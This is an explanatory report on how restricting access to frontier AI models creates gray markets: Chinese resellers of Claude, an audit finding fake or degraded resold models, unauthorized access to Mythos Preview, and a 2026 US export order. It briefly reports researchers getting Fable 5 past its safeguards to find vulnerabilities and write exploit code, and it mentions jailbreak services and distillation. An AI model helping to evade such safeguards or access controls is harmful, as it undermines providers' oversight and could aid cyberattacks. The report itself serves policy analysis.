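# Will restricting access to frontier AI models create gray markets, and what controls them?

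## How access to AI models is restricted, and how gray markets arise

A gray market is trade in a genuine or supposedly genuine product through channels that its maker or regulator has not authorized. When the trade itself is a crime, as with stolen accounts or illegally made drugs, it is usually called a black market. Cameras, textbooks and medicines have long been sold through gray markets between countries with different prices, and access to AI models now is too. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, do not sell access to everyone, and some of the people they turn away buy it from someone else.

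### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its maker's involvement. The leading US companies keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and don't give customers a copy. Customers use these hosted models through a website or an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose maker has published the weights for download. Gomes (2026) stresses in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, adapt it and offer it to others without continuing to depend on a central provider.

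Nearly every control on access depends on this difference. The provider of a hosted model can block a request, keep a record of it and close the account that sent it. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests. The provider of a downloaded model can do none of this, and nobody can recall the copies. Gomes cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute that further training can remove such a model's safeguards within minutes.

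### Five forms of restriction

The simplest restriction is by country. OpenAI does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial sellers. Governments can add their own rules. A US export order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models treated remote access to a model as an export, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. The government lifted the order in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

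Country restrictions work only as well as the provider knows its customers, so companies have begun to restrict access by identity as well. Identity verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, uses documents, faces or company records to check who a customer is. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and also asks organizations for a legal name, address and registration number. It prompts only some users, for certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI also requires verification occasionally, and makes no exceptions for users it asks. In *Cut Off*, an essay on the prospects for access to frontier AI, Leicht expects stricter checks and more geopolitical conditions, partly because of distillation,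 which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

Requiring an approved purpose is stricter than checking identity, because a known and law-abiding customer can still be refused. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs. This is an example of vetted access, in which a developer releases a model, or its less restricted version, only to users approved in advance.

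The safeguards on Fable also restrict access, because they apply even to customers who have passed every other check. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and a weaker model answered the ones they flagged. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless. The company had set the weaker model to handle most requests about biology and chemistry, so a working biologist would have encountered the restriction far more often than a novelist. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a jailbreak service is a paid product that offers a model with its safeguards removed or bypassed. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every jailbreak, but says it aims to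 make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Finally, a company can withhold the model's weights. The other four restrictions depend on this one, because someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have to meet a provider's conditions to use the model.

High prices keep some people from using a model even where access is allowed. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and Zhang and colleagues list high prices and payment barriers, along with regional blocks, among the causes of unofficial selling. Scarce computing capacity also limits access. Leicht describes access to a frontier model as a zero-sum game, unlike a software license, which a company can issue to one more customer at little cost. For example, under its June launch plan, Anthropic would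 remove Fable 5 from its flat-rate subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had the computing capacity.

### What a refused buyer weighs

Someone whom a provider has refused can often turn to a reseller, a business that buys or gathers accounts and sells their use to others without the provider's permission. In China people often call such a business a transfer station. The reseller's price is only part of what the buyer pays. The full cost of an unauthorized route is

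price + effort of finding it + expected penalty + expected loss from a fake,

where "expected" means the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. The buyer sets this total, and what the model is worth to them, against the lawful route if one is open, against a substitute, and against going without.

Buyers who use unofficial sellers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial API sellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three of the popular ones in depth. They sent set questions to 24 of the models on offer and compared the answers with the known "fingerprint" of the advertised model. Eleven of the 24 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official channel and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprinting gives probabilities and cannot prove fraud in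 a given case, and the three sellers may not be typical of the other 14. Buyers have no easy way to run such a test themselves, and 4 of the 17 sellers had closed by the time the paper was written.

Evidence on penalties and effort is better for medicines. Harris, Nikulina and colleagues (2015), in *Prescription Drug Diversion*, surveyed 846 people in New York, South Florida and Washington, D.C., about obtaining or passing on prescription drugs illegally. People who had done both saw less legal risk than others and more often lacked prescription insurance, as the cost comparison predicts. Those who had only obtained drugs showed neither pattern once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Because of this, and because respondents volunteered through online advertisements, the survey only partly supports the comparison. The evidence on effort is stronger. Friends and family gave away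 32% of the illicitly obtained drugs and sold 27%, while dealers supplied 15% and online sources 4%, so most of these people barely had to search for a source.

The following example of the sum uses invented numbers. A student and a software developer live in a country where the provider does not sell, so neither can lawfully get the restricted model. A reseller charges $40 a month, and finding one that works takes time worth $10. A 1-in-50 chance of a $500 penalty adds an expected cost of $10. A 1-in-5 chance of getting a fake, which would cost $100 in wasted fees and spoiled work, adds another $20. The full cost is $80. A lawful open-weight model that is good enough for some purposes costs $20.

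Then the provider closes many resellers' accounts. Finding a reseller whose account still works now takes $40 worth of effort instead of $10, which raises the full cost to $110.

| Invented monthly figures | Student | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the restricted model | $150 | $400 |
| Worth of the open-weight model | $80 | $100 |
| Gain from the reseller, before | $70 | $320 |
| Gain from the reseller, after | $40 | $290 |
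| Gain from the open-weight model | $60 | $80 |

The student switches, but the developer would keep buying unless they valued the effort alone at more than $250. The number of customers has halved, but the remaining buyer is the one who gains most from the trade. The added effort drives away buyers who want the model less or have better alternatives. Whether it also drives away dangerous buyers depends on whether they are casual, like the student, or determined.

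### Four ways demand is met

Diversion means passing a lawfully supplied product, or access to it, to someone not entitled to it. Examples include a patient selling spare pills and an account holder renting out a login. Harris and colleagues point out that diversion can occur anywhere between the factory and the patient. It also does not require a sale, since their respondents gave away 47% of the drugs they passed on.

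Some sellers exploit the demand for restricted models by selling counterfeits. A reseller may advertise a frontier model but connect the buyer to a cheaper one, and the same reseller may also sell genuine access.

Demand can also lead to independent production or copying, in which someone outside the maker's control makes or reproduces the product. This can happen in an unlicensed laboratory for a drug, or through leaked weights, distillation, or a rival's own training run for an AI model. Reproducing a model's capabilities gets easier each year as the cost falls. Gomes gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on its hardware, and presented it as a rival to the leading closed models.

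Substitution occurs when a refused buyer switches, usually openly, to a different product that meets the same need. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The paper presents this as a result of American denial. But most of the rise must have come before the June 2026 export order, and the Chinese models cost far less than American ones, which would also attract buyers who had not been refused.

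A control may block one of these without affecting the others. Identity checks, for example, address diversion but do nothing to stop a rival's training run.

### Two expectations

Skeptics of restriction expect it mainly to create illicit and unsupervised supply. Gomes argues that limiting access without "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services with subsidized access, may "displace risks rather than reduce them". Without such alternatives, he expects demand to move to informal channels, offshore providers and illicit supply chains, where oversight is minimal. Displacement is the general term for a trade moving to another seller, place or method after enforcement. Gomes's evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled AI chips before US authorities broke it up in 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that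 employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade the rules, but without knowing how much use the rules prevented, nobody can tell whether risk moved or shrank. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a related argument about legal demand, that customers who see access disappear overnight learn to depend on another supplier.

The opposing view is that restricting access reduces demand and gives people time to prepare, even if the barrier is leaky or temporary. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the same export order, argues that in cybersecurity, defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. If both sides start level, attackers can do great damage before defenders finish patching. On this view, a restriction that holds for six months before the model leaks has succeeded if patching took five.

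Both camps can cite the history of encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. The United States long regulated exports of encryption products as munitions. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), from the Washington think tank New America, companies such as Microsoft and Apple had to sell weakened versions abroad, generally with 40-bit keys. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting files and email. It reached foreign users although it had been uploaded only to US sites, and the Justice Department investigated him for three years. An engineer learned that he could export a book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. By June 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. Washington relaxed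 the controls in 1996 and removed most of what remained in January 2000.

The officials in charge had never promised that export controls would stop the spread of strong encryption, so the outcome was less of a failure than it looks. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identified one of the policy's two main purposes as "to delay the spread" of strong encryption, and reported that senior intelligence officials knew their advantage would shrink in the long run. It concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide enough to matter, because American products dominated the market and few foreign firms sold software with encryption built in. Major powers, however, simply made their own. The report could not establish how much delay the controls had caused. Few people used encryption inside the United States either,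 where no export rule stopped them, so indifference might explain much of the low use abroad. The controls were eventually overtaken mostly by open foreign production and free copying, with little that resembled a gray market.

Both expectations are consistent with some illicit trade after a restriction. They differ on how large that trade is compared with the use the restriction prevented, and on whether anyone makes good use of the delay it creates. Settling this requires data from before and after a rule change, or from places with and without it, and the encryption debate had neither.

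### Why drugs are a useful comparison

Studies of restricted medicines provide such figures. Governments and manufacturers have restricted drugs in most of the ways that AI companies now restrict models, including by who may buy them, for what purpose, and in what form. Some drugs are sold only through closed distribution, which limits access to registered prescribers, pharmacies and patients, often tracked in one central record. Because these restrictions began, tightened or lapsed on known dates, researchers could compare street prices, overdoses, seizures and treatment admissions before and after each change, and check whether use of another drug rose as use of the restricted one fell. The comparison with AI models is limited, most obviously because a pill can be used only once, while a copied model file can be used repeatedly. But people refused by a pharmacist face the same calculation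 as people refused by an AI company, and researchers have often measured what happened after drugs were restricted.

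## Resold access to Claude in China

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. People there buy it anyway, often for a fraction of what American customers pay. In October 2026 The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an office building in Beijing's Haidian District, a hub for universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. A Korean column on that reporting, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), relays an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of such sellers, which is too wide a range to establish much about the size of the trade.

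Zilan Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published the most detailed account in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May. She drew on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so her account is good evidence of how the trade works but weak evidence of how many people take part.

### From account suppliers to users

The trade starts with merchants who register or acquire Claude accounts in bulk. Other suppliers provide the foreign phone numbers, payment cards and identities that the accounts need. Resellers, known as "transfer stations", run servers outside China that forward customers' requests to Anthropic through these accounts and return the answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Some are small resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site.

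*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Matt Lenhard, 2026), a post for the security startup Vectoral, describes a further layer of wholesalers who combine hundreds of accounts and replace those that Anthropic suspends. Lenhard also found price-comparison sites, affiliate programs and customer-support groups, which suggests a fairly mature business.

Qian observes that almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants own one or two links. If Anthropic shuts down a reseller, another can connect the account merchants and customers within hours. According to 안, some businesses specialize in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours.

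China's own rules do little to stop resellers. Operators of AI services are supposed to file with the government and pass a security assessment, but most resellers do neither. Qian says the authorities generally leave small operators alone and the risk grows with the size of the business. That gives resellers a reason to stay small, and may help explain why there are so many of them.

Most of the buyers are ordinary users. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists. In a mid-2026 WIRED report, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, she says Chinese developers strongly prefer American coding tools, and the reporters met academics and engineers who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. But the same resellers also serve people Anthropic would refuse in any country. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*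 (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas conversed with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April.

Anthropic cannot easily tell these customers apart, because it sees only the reseller's account and address. One account it investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Qian argues that a terrorist could hide from the provider the same way. This is a serious problem for identity checks and account bans, but less so for safeguards that screen the request itself, because resold requests still reach Anthropic's computers. Its biology classifier blocked one grant application on making a virus more transmissible, even though the request came through a platform built to conceal its users' location.

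### What the trade did after each new control

The country block is the oldest of Anthropic's three main controls. To register an account, users needed a phone number, a credit card and a matching billing address from outside China, so sellers offered ready-made accounts on Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. According to the WIRED report, transfer stations for Claude became common more recently, as a steadier source of access for startups and professionals.

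On September 5, 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates. Until then, a Chinese company could buy access through a foreign subsidiary. Resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). IANS, an Indian news agency, relied on a Korean newspaper's account of the original reporting and doesn't say when the first shell companies appeared, so they may predate the ownership rule. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax ran a reseller through a company with no visible connection to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's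 and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

The third control, identity verification for selected users, came in April 2026. Qian describes a trade in identities that grew up around such checks, including agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Her evidence is informal. She cites a precedent from Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their eyes, where sellers offered scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. That price suggests what a borrowed identity might cost but doesn't show that Claude's resellers pay for them. Many users are also never asked to verify their identity. Qian mentions in her acknowledgments that she still uses Claude from mainland China without having triggered the check.

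Access was cheap after April. Qian found Claude selling for as little as a tenth of the official price in May. At the end of June, Lenhard was tracking 49 resellers, and the ten cheapest charged 94% to 98% less than the official price. Accounts were also available in large numbers. Tom Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, cites a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Resellers should have raised their prices if identity checks had made accounts scarce, but neither Qian nor Lenhard compares prices from before and after the checks. The checks may have raised prices that were previously even lower, or resellers may have kept prices down by delivering something worse.

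In at least one case that Anthropic followed, a banned operator quickly moved to new accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

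Anthropic has since tried to act against whole organizations instead of single accounts. It said in its September report that signs of resale, or of use from China, Russia or Iran, can now trigger an identity check, and that it bans accounts that fail. In November, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) still described resellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, but it drew partly on The Information's October report, so it adds little independent evidence about what happened after September.

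China's internet regulator has also applied pressure. According to 안, who discloses a business partnership with MiniMax, it summoned the seven Chinese companies named in Anthropic's report and then narrowed its investigation to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had accused these two of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude, including some that contained Chinese police or surveillance data. Beijing had mostly tolerated Chinese companies' use of American models, but it seems to have minded more when Chinese data went to those models. The regulator had not decided on penalties, and it was investigating AI companies, not the resellers in Haidian.

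### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Qian gives the usual price as 1 yuan for $1 of official usage, or about 14% of the official price at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. Lenhard found one package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan (about $60), which is less than 2% of the official price. No reseller could pay Anthropic's normal rates and stay in business at these prices. Chinese developers explain the discount as one fish that makes three meals, meaning that the reseller gets access cheaply, cheats on what it delivers, and sells the records of what customers typed.

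Free credits are the simplest source of cheap access. Anthropic gives each new account $5 of credit, so a supplier can collect it on thousands of accounts. Qian bases this on public discussions among developers. Lenhard dealt with similar abuse as an engineer at a company that routed requests to AI models, so there is good evidence that this happens, but nobody has measured how much resold Claude access comes from it.

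Flat-rate subscriptions probably matter more. A subscriber to Anthropic's Max plan pays $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy at the per-token API price. Resellers divide one subscription among several customers and give each an hourly quota. Qian and 안 both describe this practice, and the price gap makes it plausible, but again there are no independent figures. Qian also mentions resale of unused quotas and of discounts meant for companies and schools.

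Payment fraud and theft are better documented, at least by Anthropic. In its September report, Anthropic says that resellers open accounts with fake or stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use and pay for a model. This part of the trade is a black market. Resellers pay almost nothing for access that someone else has paid for. Qian could not establish what share of the supply is obtained this way, and Anthropic does not give a figure.

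Resellers allegedly substitute cheaper models for the Claude model a customer requests, but this remains unproven. A customer who asks for Opus may get Sonnet, Haiku, or a Chinese model labeled as Opus. Users complain that answers have gotten worse, but they have no reliable way to prove substitution. Some also suspect resellers of inflating the number of tokens they bill. An inflated bill may not be deliberate, because switching frequently between accounts raises the count by making the model process the same material again at full price. Either way, the advertised discount per token overstates what the customer saves.

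Every question, answer and piece of code passes through the reseller's server, which can log it. In May 2026, Qian reported several developers' claim that resellers offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from users' logs, but she called systematic sale of the logs unverified. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors for use in distillation, and that intermediaries had recorded and sold them. So some intermediaries do sell logs, though this evidence comes from Anthropic, which is both the victim and a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect its account data. The price of the logs is also unknown, so the claim that they pay for the discount remains unverified.

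### The CISPA audit

The best test of what resellers deliver is a March 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German center for information security. They started with the 2,113 papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 that had code available. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those (22.8%) used at least one unofficial seller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the sellers' addresses to find other projects that used them, added any new sellers they found in those projects, and repeated the search until no new sellers appeared. This produced the audit's full set of 17 sellers and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

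Private individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid Chinese corporate registration. Four of the services closed, two of them while the researchers were still taking measurements.

The closer tests covered eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each of three sellers. The researchers put the same questions to each seller's version of a model and to the official API three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the medical exam fell from 83.82% through the official API to about 37% through resold access, and on legal questions it scored at least 40 percentage points lower at all three sellers. But on science and mathematics tests, the best of the three sellers averaged only 2.64 points below the official API.

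Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official ones. The model that two of the sellers offered as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. The researchers checked the fingerprint test on endpoints they had set up themselves with known models. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time.

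Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the audit's fingerprint test at all three sellers, so a swapped model probably doesn't explain the collapse in medical scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers provided the real model but saved money by cutting back the reasoning it does before answering. The two apparent fakes of GPT-5 lost only 2 to 8 points on a competition mathematics test. Buyers therefore can't reliably tell from the quality of the answers whether they got the right model.

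Price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints. The audit gives prices for three examples of apparent substitution. All three cost at least as much as the official model, and one cost about seven times as much, whereas Qian and Lenhard describe steep discounts. The auditors compare the market to one for used cars in which only the seller knows which cars are bad, because buyers won't pay extra for honesty they can't check, so honest sellers have little reason to stay. Some resellers outside the audited group now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, and independent sites now test resellers.

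Zhang and colleagues caution that failing a fingerprint test doesn't prove fraud, and that passing one doesn't prove a model is genuine. Their measurements date from September to December 2025 and cover only three sellers, although Qian and 안 both write as if the researchers had audited all 17. They found the sellers through academic papers and GitHub, so they may have missed much of the market. They did not test Claude, so the share of resold Claude that is fake is unknown.

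### When a reseller makes money

A reseller profits from an account as long as

daily earnings × days before suspension > cost of the account.

In a hypothetical example, a reseller pays $200 for a month's flat subscription and $40 for the identity behind it. Its customers together pay $10 a day for usage that would cost $100 a day at the official metered price. The reseller breaks even on day 24 and makes $60 if the account lasts all 30 days.

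| Invented figures | Total cost | Days before suspension | Result at $10 a day | Daily charge needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $240 | 30 | $60 profit | $8.00 |
| Identity costs $100 more | $340 | 30 | $40 loss | $11.33 |
| Faster suspension | $240 | 12 | $120 loss | $20.00 |
| Both | $340 | 12 | $220 loss | $28.33 |
| Metered pricing | $3,040 | 30 | $2,740 loss | $101.33 |

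If the reseller keeps charging $10, either more expensive identities or faster account suspension turns its profit into a loss. But it can raise its price, and even with both controls in place it breaks even at about 28% of the official price. Some customers would leave if the price rose, but those with no lawful way to buy Claude would have little reason to.

Under metered pricing, the reseller pays Anthropic $100 for every day of use, so it has to charge slightly more than the official price. This drives away customers who came for the discount, but not developers who were refused access and would gladly pay full price. Those developers may now be better customers for an honest reseller. Anthropic's June plan to take Fable 5 out of its flat-rate subscriptions would have pushed the trade toward metered pricing.

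Stolen payment details undermine all three controls. If an account opened with a stolen card costs the reseller $15, it pays for itself in a day and a half, so Anthropic would have to suspend such accounts within hours. Metering makes no difference because someone else gets the bill. Selling logs also helps the reseller, because each dollar a day it earns lowers the break-even charge by a dollar. If a provider ended flat pricing without also tackling card fraud, the remaining cheap resellers might therefore be mostly criminal or dishonest.

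Uren expects American government efforts to disrupt the trade to have little effect, because it is profitable and will adjust to anything short of an outright ban. He thinks the June export order probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman disagree, arguing that Washington has the tools to go after resellers. Sellers have so far replaced accounts quickly, which fits Uren's view, but that record mostly concerns attacks on accounts, the cheapest part of the chain to replace. Uren finds action against particular companies more promising, since a company like Alibaba has American investors and business in the United States to lose. He doubts that the government will try it while it wants calm trade relations with Beijing.

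### How many buy, switch or give up

Nobody has published an estimate of how many people in China want Claude and cannot lawfully get it, so the share who turn to resellers is unknown. The CISPA figure of 21 projects in 92 is the closest available figure to a usage rate, but it covers only academic projects that used a model through an API and released their code. It counts researchers everywhere, including those who could have bought access officially, and leaves out anyone who had given up on an API. Most of the researchers who used unofficial sellers worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted, but the figure doesn't show what share of researchers in those places used those sellers.

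Other signs are harder to interpret. Qian notes that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and hints that hidden Chinese demand is the reason. That demand probably explains some of the use, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies. Message counts are no easier to interpret, because a few AI companies can generate more messages than a very large number of students. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

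Some users who are refused access to Claude switch to another model. Chinese models are lawful and cheap, although in mid-2026 Qian estimated that they were six to nine months behind American ones and said that developers could feel the gap when coding. ChatGPT is also off limits in China, so users who switch to it are still evading a restriction. According to the WIRED report, it is easier to reach than Claude because Anthropic has been more aggressive about banning accounts. Buyers can also use more than one model. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May bought Claude through resellers and used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

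The least is known about people who give up on getting access, because they don't appear in resellers' sales or Anthropic's logs. Chinese users often complain online that Anthropic has suspended them without warning, but no one has followed a group of them to see how many were back a week later. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing how many accounts it asks for identification, how many fail, and how much of their traffic returns under new names. Comparison sites also list resellers' prices openly, and a record of those prices from before April 2026 onward would show whether identity checks made access more expensive.

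## Models released only to vetted users: Claude Mythos in 2026

Resellers in China mostly offer Claude models that anyone in a supported country could buy. In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organizations it had chosen. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, so the restriction only had to last until defenders had patched the worst flaws.

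### The Mythos Preview leak

On April 21, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly, without authorization, since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's explanation that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group got in partly through that person's access.

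Bloomberg had good evidence that the group was using the model. It spoke to an unnamed person familiar with the matter and saw documents, and according to The Next Web the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but the demonstration can't establish that.

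The word "leak" is slightly misleading because the group used the model on computers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, and Bloomberg did not report that anyone had copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access once it found it. But the group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg's report made the access public, so two weeks of monitoring had not stopped it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes no sale. The case looks like diversion among acquaintances, which is also how most people in the survey by Harris and colleagues got prescription drugs illicitly. Making resale unprofitable would not have prevented it, because nobody seems to have been seeking a profit.

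David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. His reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If each of N people independently has a probability p of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

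As an illustration, if 2,000 people had access and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an unauthorized person in over a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. If better screening and monitoring cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, it would fall to about 18%. Vetting a company therefore does little by itself to prevent leaks if the company then gives access to a large staff.

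### The export order of June 12

Anthropic widened the program anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported on June 2 that the new members included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

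At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested weaker models, its own and others', and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It also said the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

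The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no advance notice to build one. Ordinary identity checks would not have been enough, because Anthropic accepts documents such as driver's licenses, which usually don't show citizenship. Customers who reach a model through another company's software are even harder to check. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a business could breach the order if its internal tools automatically sent a foreign employee's requests to either model. The guide calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

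The US order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but some organizations kept access to a powerful model throughout. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco could still use the older Mythos Preview. ENISA lost its access. Anthropic had vetted all three organizations, so the difference came from the export rule, not from any new finding about their trustworthiness.

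On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organizations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with the government over their access.

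Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary programmers.

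### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The shutdown was a natural experiment because it removed a popular product overnight for reasons unrelated to demand. Anthropic served Fable 5 to no customers during those 18 days, so resellers had no genuine access to divert, and anyone advertising it was almost certainly selling something else. An auditor could have counted the fraudulent offers without the fingerprint tests that Zhang and colleagues needed.

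Little seems to have come of the opportunity. Neither Anthropic nor Bove gives figures on fake offers, resale or switching to other models, but neither was trying to measure these things, so the lack of figures doesn't show that nothing happened.

The evidence is better on what customers could have switched to. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available to everyone. During the shutdown, OpenAI also launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialized for security work, for defenders it had verified. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives its score on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, as 85.6%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. A security team that lost Mythos 5 could therefore apply for a comparable model from a competitor, though how many did so is unknown. Some companies may have records of this, since Greenberg Traurig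 advised clients to record when they suspended access and any substitute they used.

Even a careful count of resellers' activity in June would have revealed little about what they would do during a ban lasting a year. Few people had come to depend on Fable 5, because the public had been able to use it for only three days before the order. Anthropic also called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, which gave customers a reason to wait.

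### Vetted access in late 2026

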